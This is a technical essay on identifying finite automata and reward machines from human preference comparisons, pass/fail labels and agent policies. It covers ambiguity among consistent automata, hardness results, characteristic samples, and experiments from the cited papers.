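Comparisons give the least information about automata that only accept or reject a sequence. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that a person never prefers a failing trajectory to a passing one. Two passing trajectories can still differ in quality, so a strict preference does not imply that the automaton accepts one sequence and rejects the other.

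When a person prefers one sequence to another, the only condition this puts on the automaton is that if it accepts the worse sequence, it must also accept the better one. Two single-state automata, one that accepts every sequence and one that rejects every sequence, therefore fit any set of comparisons, even a complete one. An agent trained on either has no reason to choose one action over another.

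Comparisons still rule out many automata. If the person prefers kd to dk, for example, no automaton that accepts dk and rejects kd can fit. But even a complete ranking doesn't determine how high a sequence must rank to pass. Suppose the person ranks every sequence that ends with the door open above every sequence that ends with only the key, and those above sequences with neither. Four automata fit: one accepts everything, one accepts any sequence in which the agent takes the key, one accepts only sequences that open the door, and one accepts nothing. Their minimal forms have one, two, three and one states, respectively. Choosing among them requires at least some pass or fail labels on individual sequences.

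## How several automata fit the same finite set of comparisons

With a finite set of comparisons, candidates can disagree about which of two sequences is better, and not only about the size of rewards. Suppose a person judges the key-and-door task by final state, makes no errors, and gives four answers:

- kd is better than k
- kd is better than d
- k is as good as d
- k is as good as the empty sequence, in which nothing happens

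The intended automaton fits all four answers. Together, these answers imply a high score for kd and a low one for the other three sequences. The first answer follows from the second and third, so three would have been enough.

### Four answers and 54 automata

An automaton with two states can't fit these answers. The empty sequence scores low and ends in the start state, so the start state scores low. The other state must score high, because kd scores high. Since k and d each score low, each must lead from the start state back to itself. But then kd also ends in the start state and scores low, which contradicts the data.

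This argument depends on the tie with the empty sequence. Without it, a two-state automaton fits the remaining comparisons. Its start state scores high, either event leads to a low-scoring state, and d leads from there back to the start state. An agent trained on that automaton could earn the high score by doing nothing.

Three states are enough, and fewer won't work because the empty sequence, k and kd must end in different states. The sequence kd needs its own state because its score differs from the other two. The empty sequence and k have equal scores, but they need different states because adding d to the empty sequence gives d, which scores low, while adding d to k gives kd, which scores high. The table names each state after the history that leads to it.

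| State | Score | Next state after k | Next state after d |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | low | after k | start or after k |
| after k | low | any of the three | after kd |
| after kd | high | any of the three | any of the three |

Two of the six transitions are the same in every automaton that fits. The transition from "start" on d has two options, because d must end in a low state. No answer restricts the other three transitions, so each has three options. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 automata, not counting different choices of numbers for "low" and "high".

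All 54 automata are minimal, since every state is reachable and no two states are redundant. If two of them computed the same scores, they would therefore be identical up to renaming of states. Any such renaming would have to match "start" with "start", "after k" with "after k" and "after kd" with "after kd", because the same histories lead to them, so the two tables would be identical. Since the 54 tables all differ, no two automata compute the same scores, and because each has just two score levels, no two rank all pairs of sequences the same way.

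The disagreements begin with very short sequences:

| Sequence | Score in the intended automaton | Automata that agree, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| dd | low | 27 |
| kk | low | 36 |
| dk | low | 45 |
| dkd | high | 39 |
| kdk | high | 18 |
| kdd | high | 18 |

In 27 of the automata, trying the door twice without the key (dd) earns the high score. The first d leads from "start" to "after k", and the forced transition on the second d then leads to "after kd". Another nine automata give dd a low score but give a high one to picking up the key twice (kk). In total, 36 of the 54 reward some sequence in which the door never opens. A majority vote among the candidates wouldn't recover the intended reward, because two thirds of them give kdk and kdd the wrong score.

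### The prefix tree and the merge test

Many learners start with an automaton that is much too large and merge its states, rather than listing every possible automaton. The usual starting point is a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix of the sequences in the data. For the four answers above, the tree has four states (the empty sequence, k, d and kd) and three transitions.

Rahmani and Fu adapt this method to comparisons. Their learner first groups the sequences that tie, either directly or through a chain of ties, so d and the empty sequence share a group although the person never compared them. Each group is a rank. A state of the tree takes the rank of its sequence, or has no rank if that sequence occurs only as the beginning of others. The learner then works through the states in a fixed order and tests whether each one can merge with an earlier one:

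1. If the two states have different ranks, it rejects the merge.
2. Otherwise it merges them provisionally. If one event now leads from the merged state to two different states, it merges those as well, and continues until every event has at most one destination.
3. If any of these further merges would combine two different ranks, it rejects the original merge.

In the example, the learner first tries to merge k with the empty sequence. This fails because the event d would then lead to both d and kd, which have different ranks. The learner then tries to merge d with the empty sequence. This succeeds because nothing follows d in the tree, so no further merges are needed. Merging d with k would also have succeeded, so whether dd scores high depends on the order of the attempts. The last state, kd, has a rank that no other state shares, so it stays separate.

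The result has three states but only three of its six transitions. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) notes the same gap in prefix trees built from pass/fail examples, and says a learner can add the missing transitions arbitrarily. Here there are two places to put d and 27 ways to fill in the missing transitions, which gives the 54 automata again.

In general, two histories may share a state unless the data contain a distinguishing continuation for them. Rahmani and Fu prove that their learner never merges u with v if the answers, or what follows from them by transitivity, rank uw and vw differently for some continuation w. The data can also rule out a merge without such a continuation. Suppose the only answer is that kk is better than the empty sequence. No single continuation separates k from the empty sequence, because the person never compared k with anything. But if k led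 back to the start state, kk would too, and it would tie with the empty sequence. Step 3 detects this conflict.

Two states can be merged without positive evidence that they are equivalent. Half of the 54 automata treat trying a locked door as equivalent to picking up the key, though nobody reported that it is. One merge can also force others, as in Rahmani and Fu's worked example, where a tree of 15 states is reduced to an automaton of four and one merge forces two more.

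The same constraint appears in work that doesn't use comparisons. Shehab and colleagues call two trajectories a negative example if the agent's behaviour shows that they must lead to different states of the reward machine. They pass these pairs as constraints to a solver, which searches for a machine that satisfies all of them.

### Why the number of states needs a limit

Larger automata can always fit too, so the candidate set needs a limit. For example, an automaton could give the same scores as the intended key-and-door automaton except for a high score on the sequence of exactly N failed attempts at the door, with no other events. This altered automaton needs N + 4 states because it has to count the attempts, and it fits the four answers for every N of at least 2. Answers about longer sequences can rule out small values of N, but if all the answers agree with the intended automaton, the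 altered one fits them whenever N is greater than the length of the longest sequence compared.

The problem predates learning from comparisons. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every Mealy machine from its outputs if the number of states is unknown, although a large share can still be identified.

If each automaton has at most n states, a finite data set can be enough to distinguish automata that rank sequences differently. When two such automata run side by side, they reach at most n² pairs of states, so a sequence of n² or more events must return to a pair it has already visited. Cutting out the loop gives a shorter sequence that ends at the same pair. So if the two automata rank any two sequences differently, they also disagree about two sequences with fewer than n² events each, and there are only finitely many of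 those. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) uses the same loop-cutting idea to compare two reward machines that share a maximum number of states.

The number of candidates depends heavily on the state limit. With at most three states, 54 automata fit the four answers. Allowing a fourth state adds 6,297, again counting only minimal automata that rank sequences differently. Of these, 3,552 give the fourth state a score level of its own, which can lie below, between or above the other two. The other 2,745 keep the two original levels.

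It is less clear where the limit should come from. Shah and colleagues, who combine comparisons with pass/fail labels, start with a small limit and raise it until their questions leave exactly one candidate. To be sure of the result, they assume a teacher who can say whether a proposed automaton is right, which they acknowledge is often impractical. Without such a teacher, the limit is an assumption about the person. Rahmani and Fu caution that finding a fitting automaton with at most n states does not show that the person's own ranking needs only n states. For example, someone whose preferences followed the altered automaton with N = 2 would give the same four answers as someone who followed the intended one, but describing the first person's preferences takes six states.

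### Finding a smallest automaton

Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether any preference automaton with at most n states fits a set of comparisons is NP-complete. Checking whether a given automaton fits is quick. But a method that could always quickly decide whether one exists would also give a quick way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

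The proof starts from the older problem of deciding whether an automaton with at most n states can accept every sequence labeled pass and reject every sequence labeled fail. Rahmani and Fu turn the labels into comparisons. Sequences with the same label tie, and every passing sequence beats every failing one. An automaton that fits the labels fits these comparisons if its accepting states rank above the others. Conversely, an automaton that fits the comparisons fits the labels if it accepts exactly the sequences with the same rank as the passing ones. Neither conversion changes the number of states, so a fast method for comparisons would also be a fast method for labels.

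The standard reference for the older problem is a 1978 paper by E. Mark Gold. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, point out that Gold's proof concerned Mealy machines, which can need fewer states than automata that accept or reject by their final state. For example, a Mealy machine can recognise the sequences that end in a particular event with one state instead of two. Two later adaptations of the proof to automata with only two events, one of them in a textbook, contained errors. Lingg and colleagues give counterexamples to both and a correct proof. Rahmani and Fu's translation leaves the sequences unchanged, so comparisons are hard to fit even in a task with only two events, such as k and d.

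The difficulty comes from having to choose many merges at once. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) reviews a short proof that shows this. It starts from graph colouring, the problem of colouring the points of a network with K colours so that no two connected points match. Each point and each connection becomes an event. For a connection c between points u and v, the data label uc as passing and vc as failing, which makes c a distinguishing continuation for u and v. Connected points must then lead to different states, while unconnected points may share one. With one extra state for the start, an automaton with K + 1 states can fit the data if and only if K colours are enough. Any two unconnected points could share a state if considered alone, but each merge restricts the others, and nobody knows a fast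 general way to find a combination that works.

Finding an automaton close to the smallest size is also hard in general. Dumitru and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an automaton whose size is within any fixed power of the smallest size. This also applies to comparisons, because the translation preserves the number of states. Dumitru and colleagues prove that deciding whether an automaton with at most a given number of states fits the data remains NP-complete even with richer feedback, when the data consist of a single run with an output after every event. This holds for both Moore and Mealy machines, even with only two events and two outputs.

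These are worst-case results, and solvers can handle many moderate cases. In *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016) translate the search for a smallest pass/fail automaton into a logical formula and give it to a general-purpose solver. With 50 labelled sequences per target state, their best method took 80 seconds on average for targets with 10 states and about 15 minutes for targets with 20.

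The difficulty of finding an automaton is separate from whether it is unique. A reader can find a three-state automaton for the four answers above with pencil and paper, but 54 such automata fit them. Another data set might have only one smallest automaton, yet a solver might need days to find it. More computing power helps in the second case, but in the first it only produces the 54 candidates faster.

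### How often several smallest automata fit

Ulyantsev and colleagues also looked for every smallest automaton that fits a data set. Their method uses the prefix tree and treats each state of the final automaton as a colour, much as in the proof above. Each time the solver finds an automaton, the method adds a condition that excludes it and runs the solver again, until no other automaton of that size fits. To avoid finding the same automaton again with its states renumbered, the method requires the states to be numbered in the order a systematic search from the start state reaches them.

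The test used randomly generated data with two events and pass/fail labels, with 100 data sets for each combination of target size and amount of data. The table shows how many of each 100 data sets had more than one smallest automaton that fit the data.

| States in the target | 5 sequences per state | 10 sequences per state | 25 sequences per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 31 | 14 |
| 6 | 77 | 35 | 20 |
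| 8 | 91 | 36 | 11 |
| 10 | 99 | 43 | 12 |
| 12 | 100 | 52 | 8 |

With little data, several smallest automata usually fitted the same sequences. For a 10-state target, five sequences per state gives 50 labelled sequences, and in 99 of 100 cases more than one smallest automaton fitted them. More data helped considerably, but at 25 sequences per state, between 5 and 20 of every 100 data sets still had more than one smallest automaton across all the target sizes tested. The published figures don't show how many automata fitted each data set.

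These figures are probably optimistic for comparisons. A label places a sequence in one of two groups, while a comparison only relates two sequences to each other. Unless the learner knows in advance that there are just two score levels, conveying the labels of 50 sequences takes at least 49 comparisons. Real preferences may also have more than two levels. Finally, the count covers only the smallest automata, though larger ones fit too.

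The method also deliberately leaves out one kind of ambiguity. If no sequence in the data uses a transition, Ulyantsev and colleagues make it lead back to the state it starts from, so automata that differ only in unused transitions count as one. In the key-and-door example, this fixes three transitions and reduces the 54 automata to two. One is the intended automaton, and the other gives the high score for trying the locked door twice.

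## Which sets of comparisons fix the states and transitions

Five more answers reduce the 54 three-state automata to the intended one. For each answer, the person compares a new sequence with either k, which scores low, or kd, which scores high, and every comparison is a tie.

| New answer | What it settles | Automata removed | Automata left |
|---|---|---|---|
| dd is as good as k | d leads from "start" back to "start" | 27 | 27 |
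| kk is as good as k | k does not lead from "after k" to "after kd" | 9 | 18 |
| kkd is as good as kd | k leads from "after k" back to "after k" | 9 | 9 |
| kdk is as good as kd | k leads from "after kd" back to "after kd" | 6 | 3 |
| kdd is as good as kd | d leads from "after kd" back to "after kd" | 2 | 1 |

Fixing the transition on k from "after k" takes two answers. Once kk is known to score low, the second k can still lead to "start" or back to "after k", because both states score low. Adding d distinguishes them, since kkd scores low if the second k leads to "start" and high if it leads back to "after k". Each of the other open transitions takes one answer. One of the original four answers was redundant, so eight answers are enough to identify the intended automaton among all automata with at most three states.

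### The four conditions

A characteristic sample is a data set from which a given algorithm recovers a given target. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) traces the idea to Gold and defines it relative to both the target and the algorithm, so data that are enough for one algorithm may not be enough for another.

Rahmani and Fu adapt the idea to comparisons. Their definition starts from the minimal form of the true automaton and takes the shortest history that leads to each state, using alphabetical order to break ties. In the key-and-door task these are the empty sequence, k and kd. The nucleus consists of the empty sequence and every extension of a shortest history by one event, which here gives k, d, kk, kd, kdk and kdd. Each extension uses a different transition, so the nucleus covers all six. A sample is characteristic if it meets four conditions:

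1. Transitions: every nucleus sequence is a compared sequence or the beginning of one.
2. Separation: whenever a shortest history w and a nucleus sequence u lead to different states, there is a continuation y for which the data include both wy and uy and the answers imply that the two are not tied.
3. Representation: at least one compared sequence ends in each state.
4. Ordering: for any two compared sequences that are tied or strictly ranked, the answers imply that relation, either directly or through a chain of other answers.

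The original four answers fail the transition condition because no compared sequence begins with kk, kdk or kdd. They also fail the separation condition. For example, k and d lead to different states, and the continuation d would separate them, but the person never ranked dd.

With the five new answers, the sample meets all four conditions. The continuation d separates the empty sequence from k and kk, and also k from d. All other pairs that need separating already have different scores. Ties link the five low-scoring sequences to one another, and likewise the four high-scoring ones, so a strict preference for kd over k is enough to order every pair.

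### What the guarantee covers

Given a characteristic sample, Rahmani and Fu prove, their learner returns the true automaton in its minimal form. The separation condition blocks every wrong merge. The ordering condition ensures that a right merge never fails, because sequences that really tie have the same rank in the prefix tree. The running time is

O(m³|Σ|² + |S|³),

where m is the total length of the compared sequences, |Σ| is the number of events and |S| is the number of comparisons. The second term comes from working out everything that the answers imply. Finding a smallest consistent automaton is NP-complete in general, but for characteristic samples this learner does it in polynomial time.

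The conditions also restrict the set of candidate automata, whichever learner is used. Suppose the true automaton has n states and no outcomes are incomparable. By the separation condition, the n shortest histories must lead to n different states in any consistent automaton, so every consistent automaton has at least n states. If it has exactly n, each state is reached by one of the shortest histories. Each nucleus sequence is separated from all but one of the shortest histories, so it must lead to the same state as that one. This determines every transition, and the other two conditions then determine the order of the scores. If candidates are limited to n states, the true automaton is therefore the only one, up to the names of states and the size of the scores.

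This argument fails at a limit of n + 1. Suppose the person has a different rule in mind, under which trying the door before taking the key jams the lock for good. The automaton for this rule needs a fourth, low-scoring state, "jammed", which it never leaves. It fits all nine answers, because none of them involves a sequence where the agent tries the door and then takes the key. But it gives dkd a low score, whereas the three-state automaton gives it a high one. The same nine answers are not a characteristic sample for this person, since the nucleus now includes dk. The learner still returns the three-state automaton, and its output doesn't indicate that this automaton is wrong.

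Software testers face the same limitation when they check a system against a specification. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes the W-method, which builds a finite set of tests from the specification. Any system that passes them all and has no more states than the specification must behave identically to it on every input. Kruger, Junges and Rot note in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) that no finite set of tests is enough without a bound on the system's number of states. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states allowed, and *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes this growth as unavoidable.

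A user who has only the answers can't tell whether a sample is characteristic, because the definition refers to the true automaton. The exception is the ordering condition when the person never calls two outcomes incomparable. The user can then check it by looking for pairs whose relation the answers leave open. A user can also test all four conditions against the automaton the learner returned. If that automaton has n states and passes, any automaton that fits the answers but ranks some pair differently has more than n states. This helps a user who has independent reason to believe that n states are enough.

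### The bee-robot experiment

Rahmani and Fu tested their learner on the bee-robot task, with answers generated from a known automaton. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) introduced the task with an automaton of six states and four ranks. The three events are t, d and o, for pollinating tulips, daisies and orchids, so there are 18 transitions to learn. Rahmani and Fu generated random sequences by adding t, d or o or stopping at each step, each with probability one quarter. They drew ten samples of each size and compared each sequence with a third of the others in one experiment and half in the other.

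The table shows how many of the ten samples were characteristic and how many of the ten runs returned the true automaton. The numbers of answers are estimates that count each pair once, and they would be higher if each sequence drew its third or half independently.

| Sequences | Answers (a third) | Characteristic | Correct | Answers (half) | Characteristic | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
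| 50 | 408 | 0 | 1 | 612 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,650 | 0 | 3 | 2,475 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 6,633 | 3 | 6 | 9,950 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 14,950 | 3 | 3 | 22,425 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 26,600 | 4 | 4 | 39,900 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 41,583 | 4 | 4 | 62,375 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 59,900 | 8 | 8 | 89,850 | 9 | 9 |
| 700 | 81,550 | 8 | 9 | 122,325 | 10 | 10 |

The largest samples took about 40 seconds of computing time on average on an ordinary PC, but human time would be a problem. For an automaton with six states, the smallest number of answers that worked nine times out of ten was about 9,950, which would take a person almost 28 hours at ten seconds each.

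Random sampling wastes nearly all of that effort. Someone who already knew the automaton could build a characteristic sample from just the 19 sequences in the nucleus plus ddo and ood. The sample would need only 22 answers: 17 ties to link the sequences within each rank, four strict preferences between ranks, and one answer of "incomparable". A learner can't pick these questions in advance, but it could avoid much of the waste by choosing each question based on earlier answers, as Hsiung and colleagues do.

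Small samples failed mostly because they missed transitions or separations. Six nucleus sequences have three events each, and a random sequence has only a 1 in 64 chance of beginning with any particular one of them. In samples of 300 or more sequences, with each sequence compared with a third of the others, the only condition that failed was the ordering condition. This is probably because very few distinct sequences contain only tulips (t, tt, ttt and so on). Each is a quarter as likely as the one before, and they tie only with one another. If the random comparisons leave one of them unlinked, the learner gives it a rank of its own, which a single tie linking it to the others would fix even though thousands more comparisons between other sequences would not.

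Some samples gave the right automaton without being characteristic. At 50 and 100 sequences, none of the 40 samples met the conditions, yet 8 runs succeeded, because an untested merge can be right by chance. The learner's fixed merging order decides which untested merges it tries first, and so in effect selects among the candidates. A sample can also lack a nucleus sequence without causing an error, because another history that reaches the same state may exercise the same transition.

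The learner can't find the true automaton, even by luck, if the sample fails the ordering condition. When the answers do not imply a tie or preference between two compared sequences, the learner's output treats them as incomparable or gives them different ranks. The results almost all fit this. With 200 or more sequences, the number of correct runs equals the number of samples that met the ordering condition in every setting except 700 sequences compared with a third. There, two samples failed the condition but only one run was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the definitions and may be a misprint.

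### When true answers mislead the learner

In the usual pass/fail setting, adding correctly labelled examples to a characteristic sample does not stop the learner from recovering the target. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) requires this of a characteristic sample, even when an adversary chooses the added examples. Rahmani and Fu's conditions lack this property, because an added answer can introduce a new sequence and break the ordering condition.

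The learner goes wrong if a true tenth answer, that kdkd is better than k, is added to the nine key-and-door answers. No answer compares kdkd with kd or anything tied with it, so the learner gives kdkd a separate rank. It then cannot merge kdk with kd, because that would send kdkd to the same state as kdd, which has a different rank. The result has five states instead of three, and some transitions are missing. The intended automaton is still the only one with at most three states that fits all ten answers, so a solver that searched for a smallest consistent automaton would find it. This learner would recover it if it also asked whether kdkd is as good as kd.

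Losing the ties has a more drastic effect, and it can happen when a form offers only "left" and "right". If each of the nine sequences appears in at least one strict comparison, each gets its own rank and every merge fails. The learner returns the nine-state prefix tree without generalising at all.

### Errors in the answers

The guarantee also assumes that every answer is correct, and a single mistake can go unnoticed. If the person mistakenly says that kk is as good as kd, rather than as good as k, the nine answers remain consistent. The learner then returns a three-state automaton that fits them and gives a high score for picking up the key twice. The sample also meets all four conditions when a user tests them against this automaton. With an error rate of 1%, the chance that eight answers are all correct is about 92%, but about 100 of 9,950 answers would be wrong.

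State merging can tolerate some errors if the learner knows roughly how common they are. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), a paper on additions to a Python library for learning automata, sketches a method for outputs with random labelling errors. The method counts how many observations would disagree with the majority after a merge, and rejects the merge if that many disagreements would be too improbable at the estimated error rate. It works with observed outputs, so applying it to comparisons would also require a model of how a wrong answer affects the inferred ranks. Because it allows some disagreements instead of rejecting a merge at any conflict, it can accept a merge that contradicts a few correct answers.

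A learner can also rely on assumptions about how the data arise instead of conditions on the individual sample. Cheng (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word*, studies pass/fail automata with two events and randomly chosen transitions. The learner sees random sequences of a fixed length, each with one label. Cheng proves that, for all but a vanishing share of such automata, a polynomial number of labels is enough to predict new random sequences of the same length with an error rate as low as desired. But in a baseline version where the sequence length equals the number of states n, the bound on the first batch of data grows roughly as n to the power 573,722. A low error rate on random sequences is also a weak assurance for a reward, because an agent in training searches for sequences with high scores, and those may include the rare ones that the predictor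 gets wrong.

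## Sequences that the environment or the data never contain

Extra comparisons can rule out candidate automata only if they include sequences on which the remaining candidates differ. Some sequences never appear, however many comparisons the person makes, because the environment can't produce them or because the agent that gathers the trajectories never takes the actions that would produce them.

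### Attainable sequences

Suppose the key-and-door task is set in a building where the only route to the door passes over the key, and the agent picks the key up automatically. Then d never occurs before k, so every event sequence that can occur is empty or begins with k. Xu and colleagues call a trajectory attainable if each of its steps has positive probability, and an event sequence attainable if some attainable trajectory produces it. In this building, kd and kdd are attainable, but d and dkd are not.

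Now suppose the person compares every pair of attainable sequences by final state and makes no errors. No answer tests where d leads from "start", because the automaton is in "start" only before the first k. Three rankings remain possible for automata with at most three states:

| Where d leads from "start" | Score of d | Score of dd | States after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| start (intended) | low | low | 3 |
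| has key | low | high | 3 |
| opened | high | high | 2 |

In the last row, "start" and "has key" have the same score and the same next states, so they merge into the only two-state automaton that fits. A learner that looks for a smallest consistent automaton therefore returns one that gives a high score for trying the door with or without the key, and further data from this building will never correct it. A higher limit on states adds more candidates, since an automaton can treat everything after an initial d in any way.

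Inside the original building, the candidates agree on every sequence the agent can produce, so the same behaviour is best under all of them and the ambiguity is harmless. The ambiguity matters when someone reuses the reward in a building where the door is next to the entrance, because an agent trained there on the two-state machine can earn the high score by trying a locked door.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Several reward machines can encode the same environment's rewards, they note, and these machines may differ on sequences that the environment rules out. Their learner observes rewards directly. If episodes are long enough, it almost surely ends up with a machine that is equivalent to the true one on all attainable sequences, and with an optimal policy for that environment. The proof asks for episodes of at least

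2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine. With 16 environment states and four machine states, that is 655,359 steps.

Much shorter episodes worked in the experiments, although these used a fast merging algorithm that the guarantee doesn't cover. In one experiment, a simulated car had to cross a residential area under right-of-way rules that required it to stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and never to stop at intersections on priority roads. With episodes of 100 steps, a typical run produced a machine that differed from the true one but was equivalent to it on all attainable sequences. The car would drive equally well with either machine, but their diagrams would look like two different sets of rules.

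### Learning from an agent's policy

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies the same problem with a different kind of data. The learner receives an agent's optimal policy for a hidden reward machine, rather than comparisons or rewards. This policy gives the probability of each action for each position in the environment and each attainable history of events. The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it gives every action some probability and eventually produces every attainable sequence, which leaves the environment as the only limit on what the learner can observe.

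Two reward machines are policy-equivalent for a given environment if their optimal agents behave identically after every attainable history. Machines that output the same rewards on every sequence are policy-equivalent, but order-equivalent machines need not be. For example, the automata with final scores 0, 1, 10 and 0, 9, 10 rank all sequences alike, but their optimal agents take different routes. Policy-equivalent machines need not be order-equivalent either. If episodes never end, adding 1 to every reward leaves the agent's policy unchanged, but it changes how someone who sums the rewards would compare a long finite sequence with a short one.

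As with the negative examples described earlier, a solver looks for a machine that keeps apart any two histories after which the agent acts differently in the same position. There are infinitely many histories, so the learner has to stop at some length, which Shehab and colleagues call the depth. They prove that a depth of

|S| · u²

is enough to recover a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, where |S| is the number of environment states and the true machine has at most u states.

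The proof cuts out loops, as in the earlier argument for two automata running side by side, but it runs the environment alongside the true and learned machines, so there are at most |S| · u · u combinations of states. If the learned machine wrongly sent two very long histories to the same state, cutting out the loops would leave two shorter histories that it also wrongly sent to one state. These are still attainable, because each loop starts and ends in the same environment state, and they are short enough to be in the data, so the solver would have rejected that machine. In a 2026 follow-up, Shehab and colleagues prove that the same depth is enough when the learner must also work out which event each environment state produces.

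The argument also works for comparisons under final-state scoring. If two automata with at most n states rank some pair of attainable sequences differently, they also do so for a pair that the environment can produce in fewer than |S| · n² steps each. Without an environment, the bound is n². The extra factor of |S| ensures that the environment can still produce the shortened sequences. The argument fails under summed scoring, because cutting out a loop also removes the rewards collected along it.

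### How many machines fit a policy

Shehab and colleagues used the solver to list every machine with up to a chosen number of states that fitted the data. The table compares the depth they used with the depth that guarantees success.

| Task | Environment states | State limit | Depth used | Guaranteed depth | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 4 | 6 | 256 | 6, all renamings of the true one |
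| Stack blocks in three arrangements in order | 60 | 3 | 9 | 540 | 2, both renamings of the true one |
| Stack blocks, avoiding a bad arrangement | 60 | 3 | 8 | 540 | one smaller than the true one, up to renaming |
| Stack blocks, avoiding a bad arrangement | 60 | 4 | 8 | 960 | more than 1,000 |

The solver fixes the start state but numbers the others freely, so a four-state machine appears 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 times and a three-state machine twice. The first two tasks therefore have a single solution, apart from the numbering, at a small fraction of the depth that guarantees one. The depth needed also depends on the environment's layout. In a version of the patrol task with hallways between the rooms, the shortest sequence that reaches the last machine state grows from three events to five, and Shehab and colleagues used a depth of 9 to recover the machine.

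In the task with the bad arrangement, the true machine has four states. If the robot builds two arrangements in order, the machine enters a success state and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If the robot passes through the bad arrangement, it immediately gets a reward of 0.2, and the machine enters a trap state that gives no further reward. In both states the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves the blocks at random, and an observer who sees only the policy can't tell the two states apart.

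This is why a three-state machine that merges success and the trap into one final state fits. Its rewards can make up for merging them. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100 after discounting. A machine that gives a reward of 100 once on success, 0.2 once for the bad arrangement and nothing afterwards creates the same incentives for the robot.

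Longer histories may rule out some of the 1,000 four-state solutions, but they can't single out the true machine. Shehab and colleagues take the 1,000 solutions as a sign that singling out a machine of the true size requires longer histories. However, the robot behaves randomly in both final states forever, so the merged machine fits histories of any length, and so does a copy of it with a spare fourth state that no history reaches. The count of 1,000 also overstates the variety, because it includes renamed copies and copies with spare states, and many of the machines may produce the same behaviour.

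A person comparing trajectories would settle this case by preferring one that ends in success to one that ends in the trap. A policy carries no information about outcomes after which the agent has no decisions left, but it does reflect how the agent weighs risks, which noiseless comparisons under final-state scoring don't reveal.

The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, under the shorter title *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, adds experiments in which the learner sees only sample trajectories and must estimate the policy. Because of estimation errors, some pairs of histories appear to lead to different states when they don't. The learner therefore keeps only pairs that differ with high statistical confidence and looks for a machine that satisfies as many of them as possible.

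One of these experiments used a million trajectories of a simulated robot arm that had to touch three targets in a fixed order. Between 1.4% and 1.9% of the pairs were false, and no machine satisfied them all. Two machines, not counting renamed copies, satisfied the most pairs. The same two remained when Shehab and colleagues used the true machine to remove the false pairs, so noise did not cause the ambiguity. Another experiment used 200 recorded trajectories of thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. Only one two-state machine fitted the data. In that machine, the mouse first seeks water and then explores or returns home. The experiment allowed only two states, so it doesn't rule out a larger machine that fits as well.

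### Data that never change the odds

The agent in these proofs tries everything, but real trajectories often come from an agent with fixed habits. The data can then lack sequences that would reveal a difference, even when the environment readily allows them. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, give the example of a freight planner who reroutes the next period's goods whenever a delivery on a shipping lane is late. The planner's records cover the lane and its delays but never include a shipment sent on the lane just after a delay, so they can't show whether delays persist.

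Murjani and Patel study environments in which the next observation depends on the history through the state of a finite automaton. A learner has two candidate models, M and M′, and a set of histories gathered by a fixed policy. By Bayes' rule, after a history h,

odds of M against M′ = prior odds × L(h) / L′(h),

where L(h) and L′(h) are the probabilities that the two models give to the observations in h, given the agent's actions. If the models agree on every history that the policy can produce, the ratio is always 1. A learner that starts with odds of three to one still has odds of three to one after a million histories. From inside a single run, this looks the same as slow learning.

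A policy can visit every state of an automaton without producing data that distinguish it from another model. Murjani and Patel show this with a T-maze, a corridor with a fork at the end, where the agent can wait or run. In one model, the first observation is a random cue, left or right, which the automaton remembers. If the agent then waits, each observation is a coin flip, but if it runs, it observes the cue. The other model has no memory, and every observation is a coin flip whichever action the agent takes. An agent that always waits brings the first automaton into each of its two cue states half the time, so over many runs it visits every state. It still can't tell the models apart, because they differ only in what the agent observes when it runs.

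A single run would change the odds between the two models. Suppose the agent waits, sees "left" and then runs. If it then sees "right", the memory model is refuted, because that history has probability 0 under the memory model and 1/4 under the other. If it sees "left" again, the odds in favour of the memory model double. Murjani and Patel verified both the frozen-odds result and the T-maze example in the proof checker Lean.

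They also give an exact test. It runs the two models side by side and looks for a disagreeing pair: a state of each model, together with an action after which the models give some observation different probabilities. The data can separate the models if and only if the policy has a positive probability of reaching such a pair and taking that action there. When the policy's set of possible actions doesn't depend on the history, a search of the reachable pairs settles the question in time proportional to

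|Q| · |Q′| · |A| · |O|,

the numbers of states in the two models, of actions and of observations. The length of the histories doesn't matter. On 3,700 pairs of models the search agreed with a brute-force check of every possible history up to a fixed length, and it took under five seconds to certify a case with about a million pairs of states.

If the search is limited to the actions the data-gathering policy takes, it can certify that the data will never distinguish the models. To find out what is missing, the user runs the search again with more actions allowed, and it returns the nearest disagreeing pair. In the T-maze, the missing behavior is running after seeing the first cue. The test needs the models' exact probabilities. With probabilities estimated from data, it would almost always find a spurious difference, so Murjani and Patel add a tolerance, which works once the estimates are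 accurate enough.

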